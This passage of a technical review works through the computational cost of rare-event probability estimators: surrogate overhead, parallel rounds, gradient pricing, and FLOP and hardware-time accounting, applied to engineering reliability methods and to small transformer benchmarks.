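With 100 inputs, the method made over 500 times fewer calls than plain Monte Carlo. This count excludes the samples in the first estimate, which could number up to about 2.7 million at the required accuracy (own calculation), more than the number of calls plain Monte Carlo made. The function only adds up 100 numbers and subtracts the sum from a constant. A Kriging prediction compares the new input with all 600 stored ones, entry by entry, which takes 60,000 subtractions before any other arithmetic. Each prediction therefore takes hundreds of times as much arithmetic as a call to the function, and on this test the method almost certainly takes longer than plain Monte Carlo.

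The formula doesn't need to be evaluated faster, so Dubourg and colleagues used it only to check that the method works. Their second test is closer to the intended use. Each call runs a nonlinear finite-element analysis to find the load at which a curved roof buckles. The method made 10,022 calls (558 for fitting and 9,464 for correction), about half of the 20,000 that subset simulation made. Subset simulation had a slightly lower relative error, 12.4% compared with 13.8%. At equal error it would have needed about 16,200 calls, which reduces the saving to about 38% (own calculation).

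### How long a call must take

The overhead of a surrogate can be weighed against the calls it saves. Let t be the time per call. If a method makes N calls one after another and has an overhead of h seconds, it takes h + N·t seconds in total. A method with more overhead but fewer calls is faster when t is greater than

t* = (extra overhead) / (calls saved).

Suppose method A makes 60 calls and has 300 seconds of overhead, while method B makes 4,000 calls and has none. Both reach the same accuracy. A saves 3,940 calls, so t* is 300/3,940, or about 0.076 seconds. The totals for several call lengths are as follows (own calculations):

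| Time per call | Method A: 60 calls and 300 s of overhead | Method B: 4,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 microseconds | 300 seconds | 0.022 seconds |
| 0.076 seconds | 305 seconds | 305 seconds |
| 1 second | 6 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2.5 days | 167 days |

B needs 67 times as many calls as A in every row, so A ranks first by call count. That ranking is right when a call takes an hour, but B is over 13,000 times faster when a call takes 5.5 microseconds.

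That figure comes from *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), which measured both the overhead and the savings of a surrogate. Each time the algorithm trained its surrogate, a neural network, it saved 8.3 calls on a problem with 4 inputs and 36.3 calls on one with 16. The surrogate reduced total running time only if a call took more than about 12 to 17 milliseconds, depending on the number of inputs. The test functions were formulas that took 5.5 microseconds per call, so the algorithm was far slower than the base method despite making far fewer calls.

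The overhead can also grow during a run. Kriging solves equations whose matrix has one row and one column for each call so far, and solving them takes about eight times as long when the number of calls doubles. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) reports that, in a search for the best design of a corroded beam, the version with Kriging took 11 seconds with the smallest training set and 69 seconds with the largest. The faster alternatives were two to three orders of magnitude quicker. Kriging's times would hardly matter beside an hour-long simulation, but they would make up most of the running time if the limit-state function were a formula.

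Papers in neighbouring fields have begun to publish the break-even point. *ALABI* (2026), which fits surrogates for statistical inference, breaks down the overhead by step and advises using the method only when the original model is slow. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) reports how many times a fluid-flow surrogate must be used before it saves as much computation as its simulations and training required. The calculation excludes the search for a good configuration, so it covers reproducing the surrogate but not developing it. The paper also warns that its raw speed-up compares a solver on CPUs with a surrogate on a GPU.

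### Calls that can run at the same time

Elapsed time also depends on how many calls can run in parallel. A round is a group of calls whose inputs are all known before any of them starts. With enough machines, a round takes only as long as its slowest call. Most active-learning methods wait for each result before choosing the next input, so extra machines hardly reduce their elapsed time.

Published results for the four-branch function show how much this can matter. In Wang and Shafieezadeh's test, AK-MCS made 12 initial calls followed by 113 single ones, which is 125 calls in 114 rounds. Wagner and colleagues divide the input space into regions and call g at a batch of inputs in each new region. In the run they describe in detail, their method made 270 calls in nine rounds of 30. Both estimates were within 1% of their reference values. The following comparison ignores overhead and assumes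 that every call takes equally long (own calculations):

| Machines | AK-MCS | Wagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 call lengths | 270 call lengths |
| 3 | 117 call lengths | 90 call lengths |
| 30 | 114 call lengths | 9 call lengths |

AK-MCS is faster on one machine but slower on three. The length of a call doesn't change this, because longer calls slow both methods in proportion. AK-MCS still uses less than half as much machine time, so it remains the better choice for someone who pays by the processor-hour and can wait for the result.

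Dubourg and colleagues also designed their method for parallel computing. In each fitting round, they draw 10,000 inputs from the region that matters, group them into clusters, and call g at the centre of each cluster. The correction calls do not depend on one another, so they can all run in parallel if the user fixes their number in advance. For the problem with 100 inputs, the 2,700 calls would then take as long as 27 successive calls on 100 machines (own calculation). The 60 calls that Wang and Shafieezadeh's method made on the four-branch function would take at least as long as 49 successive calls, however many machines were available.

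Parallel versions of AK-MCS exist, and *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) cites several parallel methods. But the main comparisons do not measure the advantage of running evaluations in parallel. Moustapha and colleagues excluded methods that add several inputs at once from their benchmark. TNO's server accepted many inputs in a single request, but the published plots show only the number of evaluations, so sending 200 inputs together gives the same score as sending them one at a time.

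## What a gradient costs

Some rare-event methods use the gradient of g to steer samples towards failure, and their total computation depends on how much each gradient requires. In Wagner and colleagues' problem with 869 random inputs, the rival method takes 2,396 calls if its 675 gradients count as zero calls and 3,071 if each counts as one. If the engineer has to obtain each gradient by changing the inputs one at a time, the total is about 589,000 calls (own calculations).

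Let k be the extra computation, measured in calls to g, needed to get the gradient at a point where g has already been evaluated. Evaluating both g and its gradient at a point then takes the equivalent of 1 + k calls.

### From n calls down to none

The most expensive way to get a gradient requires nothing but values of g. A finite difference approximates the derivative with respect to input i as

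(g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x)) / h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only input i. With n inputs this takes n extra calls, so the price is n. Entrants in the black-box challenge had no cheaper general option, because the server returned only values. The n calls don't depend on one another, however. On n + 1 machines, the value and the gradient together take only as long as one call, although the machine time is still n + 1 calls.

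Reverse-mode differentiation gets all n derivatives in one backward sweep through the program that computed g. The sweep starts at the output and computes the sensitivity of each intermediate number, which is the rate at which g changes with that number. Suppose the program uses only additions and multiplications. For each v = a × b, the sweep increases the sensitivity of a by b times the sensitivity of v, and the sensitivity of b by a times the sensitivity of v. This takes two multiplications and two additions. For each v = a + b, it takes only two additions.

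The value of g and all its partial derivatives can be computed together with at most five times the arithmetic of the value alone, so the gradient adds at most four times that arithmetic, however many inputs g has. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a bound of this kind in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (1983), and Andreas Griewank gave the factor of five in *On Automatic Differentiation* (1989). The bound does not cover the memory needed to store intermediate numbers.

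Structural engineers use the same idea under the name of the adjoint method. For a linear structure, a finite-element program solves K·u = f, where u is the vector of displacements, K the stiffness matrix and f the loads. Suppose the structure fails when some combination of displacements, cᵀu, exceeds a limit, so that g is the limit minus cᵀu. Differentiating the equation with respect to input xᵢ gives

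K·(∂u/∂xᵢ) = ∂f/∂xᵢ − (∂K/∂xᵢ)·u.

Solving this for every input would take n more solves. The adjoint method solves Kᵀλ = c once instead, and then computes every derivative from

∂g/∂xᵢ = −λᵀ(∂f/∂xᵢ − (∂K/∂xᵢ)·u).

The extra solve uses the same matrix as the original solve, so a program that has kept its factorization of K can do it with much less computation than a call. An earthquake simulation has to go back through all its time steps, which usually takes around as much computation as one call, or more.

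A gradient can also take little or no computation. If g is a constant minus a weighted sum of the inputs, its gradient is the same everywhere and only has to be computed once.

Gradients take this little computation only if someone has written the derivative code or the model runs in software that can differentiate it. In *Hamiltonian MCMC Methods for Estimating Rare Events Probabilities in High-Dimensional Problems*, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2020) point out that the complexity of many engineering models makes automatic differentiation difficult or impossible.

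### A backward pass without weight gradients

Neural networks run in software that can differentiate them, so a gradient takes a small constant multiple of the computation in a forward pass. The usual figure of two forward passes comes from training, and an estimator can need only about one.

The reason is visible in a single linear layer, y = Wx. Let W have 2,048 rows and 512 columns, or about a million weights. Computing y takes one multiplication and about one addition per weight, which is 2.1 million FLOPs. The backward pass arrives at this layer with a vector δ, the gradient of the final output with respect to y. It can then compute two different things:

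- The gradient with respect to the input x is Wᵀδ. This is another multiplication by the same million weights, so it takes another 2.1 million FLOPs.
- The gradient with respect to the weight in row i and column j is δᵢ·xⱼ. There are a million of these products, and the program adds each one to a running total over all the tokens, which again takes 2.1 million FLOPs.

During training, the backward pass computes weight gradients to update the weights and input gradients to carry the calculation back to earlier layers. Together these take about as much computation as two forward passes. A rare-event estimator doesn't update the weights, so it needs only the input gradients, which take about as much computation as one forward pass. Evaluating a sample and its gradient is therefore equivalent to about two forward passes, instead of three in training.

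Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, is a small exception. Some of its operations multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so the backward pass has to compute a gradient for each. At the benchmark's input lengths, these multiplications make up about 1% of the arithmetic in a standard layer of width 512 (own calculation).

The saving isn't automatic, because common software computes gradients for all trainable weights unless the user turns this off. Two researchers running the same estimator could therefore use different amounts of compute. This setting determines whether the hypothetical weak importance sampler described earlier performs worse than plain Monte Carlo or matches it.

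### Recounting a Hamiltonian sampler

Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht's method takes a gradient with every call. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current input as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the desired distribution has high density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion in short time steps. In each step, it uses the gradient to update the particle's momentum, moves the particle, and updates the momentum again. After several steps, it accepts or rejects the end point. The particle can travel much further than a random-walk proposal and still have a good chance of acceptance, but each step needs a new call and gradient.

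They sample from the original distribution multiplied by a smooth function of g that is near 0 for safe inputs and rises towards 1 for failing ones. They then reweight the samples to estimate the failure probability, without further calls. Their quasi-Newton version also estimates curvature from gradients collected during warm-up, again without further calls. They recommend this version for problems with more than 20 inputs.

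In every example, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht supply a formula for the gradient and count the value and gradient together as one call, so the gradient adds nothing to their call counts. Subset simulation, which they use for comparison, needs only values of g. They ran each method 500 times on each problem and reported the mean number of calls and the relative error.

Two of their examples show how much the computation a gradient takes can matter. The first is a curved limit-state function with two inputs. Their quasi-Newton sampler made 573 calls and had a relative error of 18%, while the best version of subset simulation made 5,453 calls and had a relative error of 94%. The second is a 34-storey building with 102 random loads and stiffnesses, which fails when the top storey moves too far. They tested four limits on this displacement.

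The table below converts their results to the number of calls needed for a relative error of 10% (own calculations). The conversion multiplies the published number of calls by the squared relative error and divides by 0.01, which assumes that the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of calls. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht make the same assumption in their efficiency index. For the Hamiltonian sampler, the conversion also multiplies the result by 1 + k.

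| Inputs | Failure probability | Subset simulation | Hamiltonian, price 0 | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 482,000 | 1,860 | 3,710 | 5,570 | 5,570 |
| 102 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 26,700 | 27,000 | 53,900 | 80,900 | 2.8 million |
| 102 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 53,000 | 26,500 | 53,000 | 79,600 | 2.7 million |
| 102 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 103,000 | 22,000 | 44,000 | 66,000 | 2.3 million |
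| 102 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 157,000 | 18,300 | 36,500 | 54,800 | 1.9 million |

With two inputs, the number of calls counted per gradient doesn't change which method is more efficient. Finite differences take two calls per gradient, and subset simulation would be more efficient only if a gradient took more than about 258.

For the building, which method does better depends on the failure probability and on how many calls a gradient counts as. At a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, the methods tie even when gradients aren't counted, although Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht say that their sampler gives better results in all four cases. It made fewer calls (6,114 against 7,400) but had a slightly larger relative error (21% against 19%). At 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the sampler does better if gradients aren't counted, ties if each counts as one call and does worse if each counts as two. The break-even value rises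 to about 3.7 calls per gradient at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.6 at 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The ties are only approximate because rounding in the published errors and noise from the 500 runs could shift the converted figures by around 10%.

The break-even point rises because subset simulation needs more levels to reach a rarer failure. Between the first and last displacement limits, subset simulation's calls grew from 7,400 to 12,815 and its relative error from 19% to 35%. The Hamiltonian sampler's calls grew from 6,114 to 8,117, but its relative error fell from 21% to 15%.

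Reverse-mode differentiation takes at most 4 times the arithmetic of one function evaluation, and three of the four break-even values for the building are below that limit. Anyone choosing between these methods therefore needs to know how much arithmetic a gradient takes in their model. In this example the displacement is a simple formula, and computing all 102 derivatives takes roughly as much arithmetic as computing the displacement (own calculation). It is therefore more realistic to count each gradient as one function evaluation than as zero, the figure used in the published count.

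Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht concede that their methods will not be competitive with subset simulation if the gradients must come from numerical schemes. The recount supports them for problems with many inputs. Across the 15 such settings they report, the highest break-even point with subset simulation is about 58 calls per gradient (own calculation). It occurs for a strongly curved function with 100 inputs, for which finite differences would need 100 calls per gradient.

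The concession is too pessimistic for their two-input problems. If a finite-difference gradient counts as two performance-function calls, at least one of their two Hamiltonian samplers still beats subset simulation on each of these problems. The quasi-Newton version falls behind only on the four-branch function, by about 15% (own calculations).

How gradients are counted also affects an earlier comparison, *A Direct Hamiltonian MCMC Approach for Reliability Estimation* (Nikbakht and Papakonstantinou, 2019), which gave all methods roughly the same number of calls on each problem. On one problem, a damped oscillator shaken by random noise, with 101 inputs, the quasi-Newton Hamiltonian sampler had a relative error of 24% at about 11,000 calls, against 32% for the better version of subset simulation. For a rarer failure, at about 13,600 calls, the errors were 29% and 41%. If a gradient counts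 as one call, the Hamiltonian sampler did twice as much work as subset simulation both times. Correcting for this puts it slightly behind in the first case and level in the second (own calculations).

For this oscillator, though, it is fair to assume that gradients need no extra computation. Its displacement at any moment is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights are the same in every run. Once the program has the weights, it can look up the gradient.

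### The same group's method without gradients

Papakonstantinou's group has since developed a version that does not need gradients, designed for black-box models. *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (Eshra and Papakonstantinou, 2025) explains that deriving the gradient of a complex model can be cumbersome or infeasible, and that finite differences are impractical with many inputs.

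It keeps the idea of sampling from a smoothed distribution but replaces the Hamiltonian moves with

x′ = √(1 − β²)·x + β·ξ,

where ξ is a new draw from the standard normal distribution and β, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. If x is standard normal, so is x′, however many inputs there are. The accept-or-reject step therefore only has to compare the smooth function of g at the old and new points, which takes one new call.

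Without a gradient, a chain that starts at a typical input might take a long time to reach a failure, so Eshra and Papakonstantinou search for failures first. They usually draw 300 inputs from a distribution with twice the normal standard deviation and keep the 10% or 20% closest to failure. They start chains from these that move towards inputs with *low* probability under the original distribution, which drives the chains outwards quickly. They stop once they have enough failing inputs and use some of them as starting points for the main chains. The inputs from this search do not enter the estimate, so their distorted distribution does no harm.

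The replacement move is itself a Hamiltonian move. Wang, Broccardo and Song (2017), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis*, studied Hamiltonian moves inside subset simulation. At each level the sampler needs normally distributed inputs that satisfy a yes-or-no condition on g, so there is no smooth function of g to differentiate. As long as the particle stays within the allowed region, its path has an exact formula,

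u(t) = u·cos t + p·sin t,

where u is its starting position and p its random starting momentum. Setting β = sin t gives Eshra and Papakonstantinou's move for t up to a quarter-turn. A Hamiltonian sampler in this setting has a gradient price of zero because it never uses the gradient of g.

Eshra and Papakonstantinou also tested their method on the 34-storey building, at the three rarer failure probabilities. It made 7,540 calls each time. According to the published settings, 5,000 of these were steps in the main chains and 2,000 were new samples to work out the scale of the smoothed distribution, leaving 540 for the initial search (own calculation). The relative errors were 14%, 22% and 27%. To reach a relative error of 10%, the method would need about 14,800, 36,500 and 55,000 calls (own calculations).

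These figures make the older Hamiltonian sampler harder to justify. At a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the newer method is more efficient even if gradients are left out of the count. The Hamiltonian sampler is more efficient only if a gradient takes less computation than about 0.7 calls at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2 calls at 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Compared with subset simulation, it broke even at 1, 3.7 and 7.6 calls per gradient in the same three cases. Whether a gradient is worth computing therefore depends on the best available method that doesn't use one.

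The two methods differ in more than their use of gradients, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping them. For example, the older method reuses its existing samples to work out the scale of the smoothed distribution. These other differences may account for much of the improvement. On a function with two inputs and a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, the newer method needs about a seventh as many calls as the better of the two older samplers, even when the older sampler's gradients aren't counted (own calculation).

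### Scoring every token swap at once

Gradients can save far more calls when the input is text, because the number of possible changes is so large. To define a gradient for text, researchers represent the token at each position as a one-hot vector. In the benchmark models, this vector has 48,262 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies the vector by a table of embeddings, which picks out the 512 numbers that represent the token. The multiplication also works when the entries are fractions, so the target's logit has a derivative with respect to every entry.

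Let hᵢ be the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the embedding at position i, and let e_a be the embedding of token a. Replacing token a with token b at position i changes the logit by approximately

(e_b − e_a)·hᵢ.

One backward pass gives hᵢ for all positions. Multiplying these vectors by the embedding table then scores every possible replacement at every position. In *HotFlip* (2018), Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients of one-hot vectors this way to find character changes that would fool a text classifier.

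Exact scoring would take one forward pass per replacement. The benchmark's inputs have 21 to 34 tokens, each with 48,261 possible replacements, so scoring them all for one input would take 1.0 to 1.6 million forward passes. That is 15 to 25 times the benchmark's whole budget of 65,536 calls. The gradient method takes one forward pass, one backward pass and the multiplication by the embedding table (own calculations).

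That multiplication is not negligible in a small model. If the sampler scores all positions, the multiplication takes as much arithmetic as computing the logits at every position. A sampler that changes one position at a time can do the multiplication for only that position.

The gradient's advantage over exact scoring is smaller if the input distribution allows only a few tokens at each position. With 32 positions and 16 allowed tokens at each, exact scoring takes 480 forward passes (own calculation). This is still a lot for one sampler step, but it might be worthwhile for a single search.

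The approximate scores can be badly wrong because they are based on the logit changing at a constant rate from one embedding to another, whereas the network is nonlinear and the embeddings may be far apart. Samplers can safely use the scores to choose which swaps to try, provided that they check the result with a forward pass and account for how they made the choice. Poor scores then waste samples but don't bias the estimate. Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, both use token gradients to decide which inputs to draw.

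How much gradients add to the total compute depends on how often the sampler calculates a new one. A sampler that computes one gradient and then checks 100 promising swaps uses 102 passes, only one of them a backward pass. If it computes a new gradient after every forward pass, half of its passes are backward passes (own calculations, assuming a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass).

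### Charging too much for a gradient

A comparison can also overcharge a method that uses gradients. Parulekar and Liu faced this problem when they tuned their splitting method, which moves through the network's activations. They needed a way to make small changes to an activation while keeping it typical of the input distribution. One candidate was a random walk. Another was the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which proposes

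u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ.

Here u is the activation after rescaling, h is the step size, π is the distribution of typical activations and ξ is random noise. The gradient term pulls the proposal towards more typical activations.

To equalize the computation, Parulekar and Liu gave the random walk 1,500 steps and MALA 750, because MALA needs gradients. This amounts to a gradient price of 1. But the gradient in the formula is not a gradient of the language model. They had fitted π as a product of 512 independent Student-t distributions, which resemble normal distributions with heavier tails. The gradient of log π has a simple formula, and each of its 512 entries is

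−6u/(5 + u²),

where u is now the corresponding entry of the activation. The gradient and the extra terms in MALA's accept-or-reject step take about 8,000 FLOPs per proposal.

Both kinds of move also require the score of each proposal, which is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. Computing it means converting the proposal back to an ordinary activation and multiplying that by a 512 × 48,262 weight matrix, which takes about 50 million FLOPs. A gradient therefore actually took about 0.0002 times as much computation as a score evaluation, and with equal computation both methods would have had almost exactly 1,500 steps (own calculations).

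With a purpose-built program, even the gradient of the score itself would have taken about 1% as much arithmetic as the score (own calculation). The score depends on only two logits, so the program could start from just two columns of the table. Standard software might multiply by the whole table anyway.

MALA outperformed the random walk even though the comparison overstated the computation its gradients required. Parulekar and Liu compared the best setting of each method in each tuning case, and the random walk's loss was typically 2.1 times as high as MALA's. Correcting the overstatement can only help MALA, so their choice of MALA still holds. The correction may not add much to its lead, however. In the final runs, which used 900 steps per level, the scores of successive activations became nearly uncorrelated within tens of steps, so 750 steps may already have been enough.

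## What one forward pass costs in FLOPs and in time

Counts of forward passes are comparable only when each pass does the same work. A pass over a long enough input can take hundreds of times as many FLOPs as a pass over a short one, and the same FLOPs can take hundreds of times as long if the processor must handle tokens one at a time.

### Two FLOPs per parameter per token

A transformer multiplies the numbers that represent each token by a series of weight matrices, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. Processing a token therefore takes about 2N FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters used, and an input of n tokens takes about 2Nn. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this rule to estimate training compute, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still calls it the standard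 accounting.

In the standard design, a layer of width d has four attention matrices with d² weights each and two feed-forward matrices with 4d² each. That makes 12d² weights per layer, so L layers have N = 12Ld² weights.

The word "used" matters because some parameters take no part in a given pass. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Adding experts increases the number of parameters but hardly changes the FLOPs per token. The input embedding table also adds almost no FLOPs, since the program only looks up one row per token.

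The output matrix, which turns the last layer's numbers into logits, is as big as the embedding table but requires a full multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues list its FLOPs, 2 × vocabulary × width per token, but leave them out of their total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares several counting conventions, includes them. These FLOPs are a small share of the total for a very large model, but for the benchmark's small models they exceed all the others combined.

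### The attention term

The weight matrices process each token separately. In attention, a token also reads from the tokens before it, and this takes arithmetic that involves no parameters. Comparing a token with one position takes about 2d FLOPs, and adding that position's contribution to the result takes another 2d. A token in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so on average it reads from about n/2 of them. Over L layers, that comes to 4d × n/2 × L, and the full count is

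FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 2Lnd.

Only the second term grows with the input length n. With N = 12Ld², the ratio of the second term to the first is n/(12d). Attention therefore takes more FLOPs than the weight matrices once the input exceeds about 6,100 tokens in a model of width 512, or about 98,000 in one of width 8,192 (own calculations).

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the crossover at 8d instead of 12d because it assumes a third feed-forward matrix, which raises the weights per layer to 16d², and counts every pair of positions, including those that pair a token with a later one. *CWM* (2025) halves the count to exclude those pairs, as the formula above does. The right choice depends on the software, because some programs compute every pair and then discard half. The choice hardly matters for the benchmark's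 short inputs, because attention adds less than 1% either way (own calculation).

### Three counts for the benchmark's two-layer model

The two-layer model has about 6.3 million weights in its layers (12 × 2 × 512²) and about 24.7 million in its output matrix (512 × 48,262). An estimator needs to apply the output matrix only at the last position of each input, because only the logits there determine whether the target token ranks first. Software often applies it at every position anyway, because training uses the predictions at all positions.

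The table gives the FLOPs for one forward pass at 29 tokens, close to the average length across the eight distributions. The figures exclude the small attention term (own calculations).

| What the count includes | FLOPs per pass | Relative to layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 3.65 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Layers, and output matrix at the last position | 4.14 × 10⁸ | 1.1 |
| Layers, and output matrix at every position | 1.80 × 10⁹ | 4.9 |

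A forward pass that applies the output matrix at every position takes 4.9 times as much arithmetic as the layers alone, and 4.3 times as much as a pass that applies it once. The first ratio is 8.9 for the one-layer model and 3.0 for the four-layer one. A pass through the four-layer model takes four times as much arithmetic as one through the one-layer model if only the layers are counted, but only 1.3 times as much if the output matrix is applied at every position (own calculations).

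Papers may not state which parts of the model their FLOP totals cover. Parulekar and Liu report that ITGIS, one of the benchmark's importance samplers, uses 2.30 × 10¹³ FLOPs per target on the two-layer model, counting forward passes only. With 65,536 samples, that is about 3.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs per sample (own calculation), so their total probably covers only the layers.

The omission doesn't affect comparisons between methods that all run the whole model with the same software, because it changes their totals by the same factor. It matters for a method that works mainly with the output matrix, such as Parulekar and Liu's splitting method. A full forward pass is equivalent to about seven of that method's steps by the first count in the table and about 36 by the third (own calculation).

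### Longer inputs and shared prefixes

A call takes more FLOPs on a longer input, so a budget measured in calls doesn't fix the number of FLOPs. For the two-layer model, 65,536 calls take about 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOPs on the benchmark's shortest distribution (21 tokens) and 3.1 × 10¹³ on its longest (34 tokens) (own calculations, with the output matrix applied only at the last position). This doesn't distort the comparison of estimators on any one distribution, because they all use inputs of the same length, but it would if one sampler tended to produce longer texts than another.

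Deployed systems often process thousands of tokens per call, and a count of calls doesn't reflect their length. If a two-layer model of width 512 could process 4,000 tokens, one call would take about 200 times as much arithmetic as a 29-token call, and attention would account for about 40% of the longer call's arithmetic (own calculations).

A long input may begin with the same text every time, such as the instructions that a company places before each user's message. A program can process this shared prefix once and reuse the results, because each token attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the model's computations for the instructions don't depend on the message that follows. For each position and layer, the program stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in a KV cache, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens.

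Suppose 4,000 tokens of instructions precede a random message of 30 tokens, and the model has width 8,192. Caching the prefix reduces the arithmetic in the layers for each new message by a factor of about 130 (own calculation). The factor is slightly below 4,030/30 ≈ 134 because the new tokens still attend to all the cached positions. The full cost formula now counts the prefix once, in the shared term, instead of once per sample.

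How To Scale Your Model calculates that the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 8 GiB of memory in a model with 64 layers and width 8,192, at one byte per number. Samples with a common prefix can all use one copy of the cache for that prefix.

Caching can also help a sampler that changes one token at a time, since the positions before the change keep their values. Wu and Hilton's other importance sampler, MHIS, picks the position at random. With a cache, it would recompute 15 of 29 positions on average, which could cut the layers' arithmetic in its forward passes by almost half (own calculation).

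### From FLOPs to seconds

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching often takes longer than multiplying. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* defines arithmetic intensity as the number of FLOPs a computation performs per byte it moves. The roofline model then sets an upper limit on speed:

FLOPs per second ≤ min(peak rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

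Nvidia's H100 processor can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. It can therefore perform about 295 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. A computation that needs fewer FLOPs per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle while data loads.

The H100 dates from 2022, but the method is the same for newer chips. Based on Ma and Patterson's maximum figures, Nvidia's 2026 Rubin generation has about four times the H100's memory bandwidth (own calculation). They expect arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than memory bandwidth.

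Intensity depends mainly on how many tokens the processor handles together. If it reads a 16-bit weight, which takes up two bytes, and uses it for B tokens before reading the next weight, it performs 2B FLOPs for two bytes read, so the intensity is about B. An H100 therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens to approach its peak rate. The tokens can come from one long input or many short ones.

A model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The table shows the shortest possible time for one forward pass through this model on an H100, ignoring attention (own calculations).

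| Tokens in the batch | Arithmetic | Reading the weights | Minimum time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 30 | 0.49 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 0.16 ms |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | 0.016 ms |
| 3,000 | 49 ms | 4.8 ms | 49 ms | 0.016 ms |

A single 30-token input uses only about a tenth of the processor's peak rate, so the processor could run ten such inputs in one pass in the same time. Two researchers could therefore run the same estimator with the same FLOPs and measure times that differ by a factor of ten, because one runs inputs in batches of ten and the other runs them one at a time.

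Narrow models are harder to run efficiently. The processor must also read the inputs and write the results, so the exact intensity for a batch of B tokens and a matrix with D rows and F columns is 1/(1/B + 1/D + 1/F). For the benchmark's 512-by-2,048 feed-forward matrices, an H100 needs about 1,050 tokens to reach its peak. For a 512-by-512 attention matrix, the intensity never exceeds 256, so memory limits the speed at any batch size (own calculations), unless the software combines operations without sending intermediate results to memory.

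Real programs also fall short of the roofline. H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised peak, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters generating one token at a time. On one of these models, with 2,048 tokens of context, the L4, a cheaper Nvidia card, reached about 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27%. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but was only about 3.7 times as fast (own calculation).

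Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the CPU takes to launch each small operation, which neither FLOPs nor the roofline includes. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of operations and replayed it with a single command. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%. That supports the explanation but leaves much of the shortfall unexplained, because the H100 still reaches only about 34% of its limit, up from 27% (own calculation).

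Launch overhead probably matters even more for the benchmark's tiny models. At an H100's peak rate, 65,536 forward passes through the two-layer model would take about 0.12 seconds, even if the output matrix is applied at every position (own calculation). Parulekar and Liu measured a median of 72 seconds per target for ITGIS.

### Generating text and scoring text

Scoring a text means computing the probability that a model assigns to each of its tokens. All the tokens are already known, so one forward pass can process them together. When a model generates text, it must produce each token before starting the next, so the weights must be read again for every token.

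With a KV cache, scoring a text and generating it take nearly the same number of FLOPs, but generating it takes much longer. In the example above, scoring 295 tokens takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, while generating them takes at least 1.4 seconds (own calculation). *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, an open-weight model, moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP when it generates text as when it reads a prompt.

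An estimator that generates a response with one model and scores it with another of the same size therefore uses about twice the FLOPs of generation alone. But if it generates responses one at a time, scoring adds little to the running time.

Generating many responses in parallel recovers much of the lost speed, because the processor can then read the weights once for all of them at each step. The gain is limited because each response has its own KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this keeps attention limited by memory bandwidth during generation, whatever the batch size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Chen tested, stores about 131 kilobytes per token. With 60 responses of 2,048 tokens each, the caches take up as much memory as the weights, and the processor must read both for every new token (own calculations).

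### Steps that have to wait

A large batch helps only if all its inputs are available at the start. Plain Monte Carlo can draw its 65,536 inputs at the start, but ITGIS (independent token gradient importance sampling) updates its sampling distribution after every batch of 256. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling) runs 32 random walks in parallel, and each step of a walk depends on the previous one.

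| Method | Inputs evaluated | Successive rounds | Inputs per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |
| ITGIS | 65,536 | 256 | 256 |
| MHIS | 98,304 | 3,072 | 32 |

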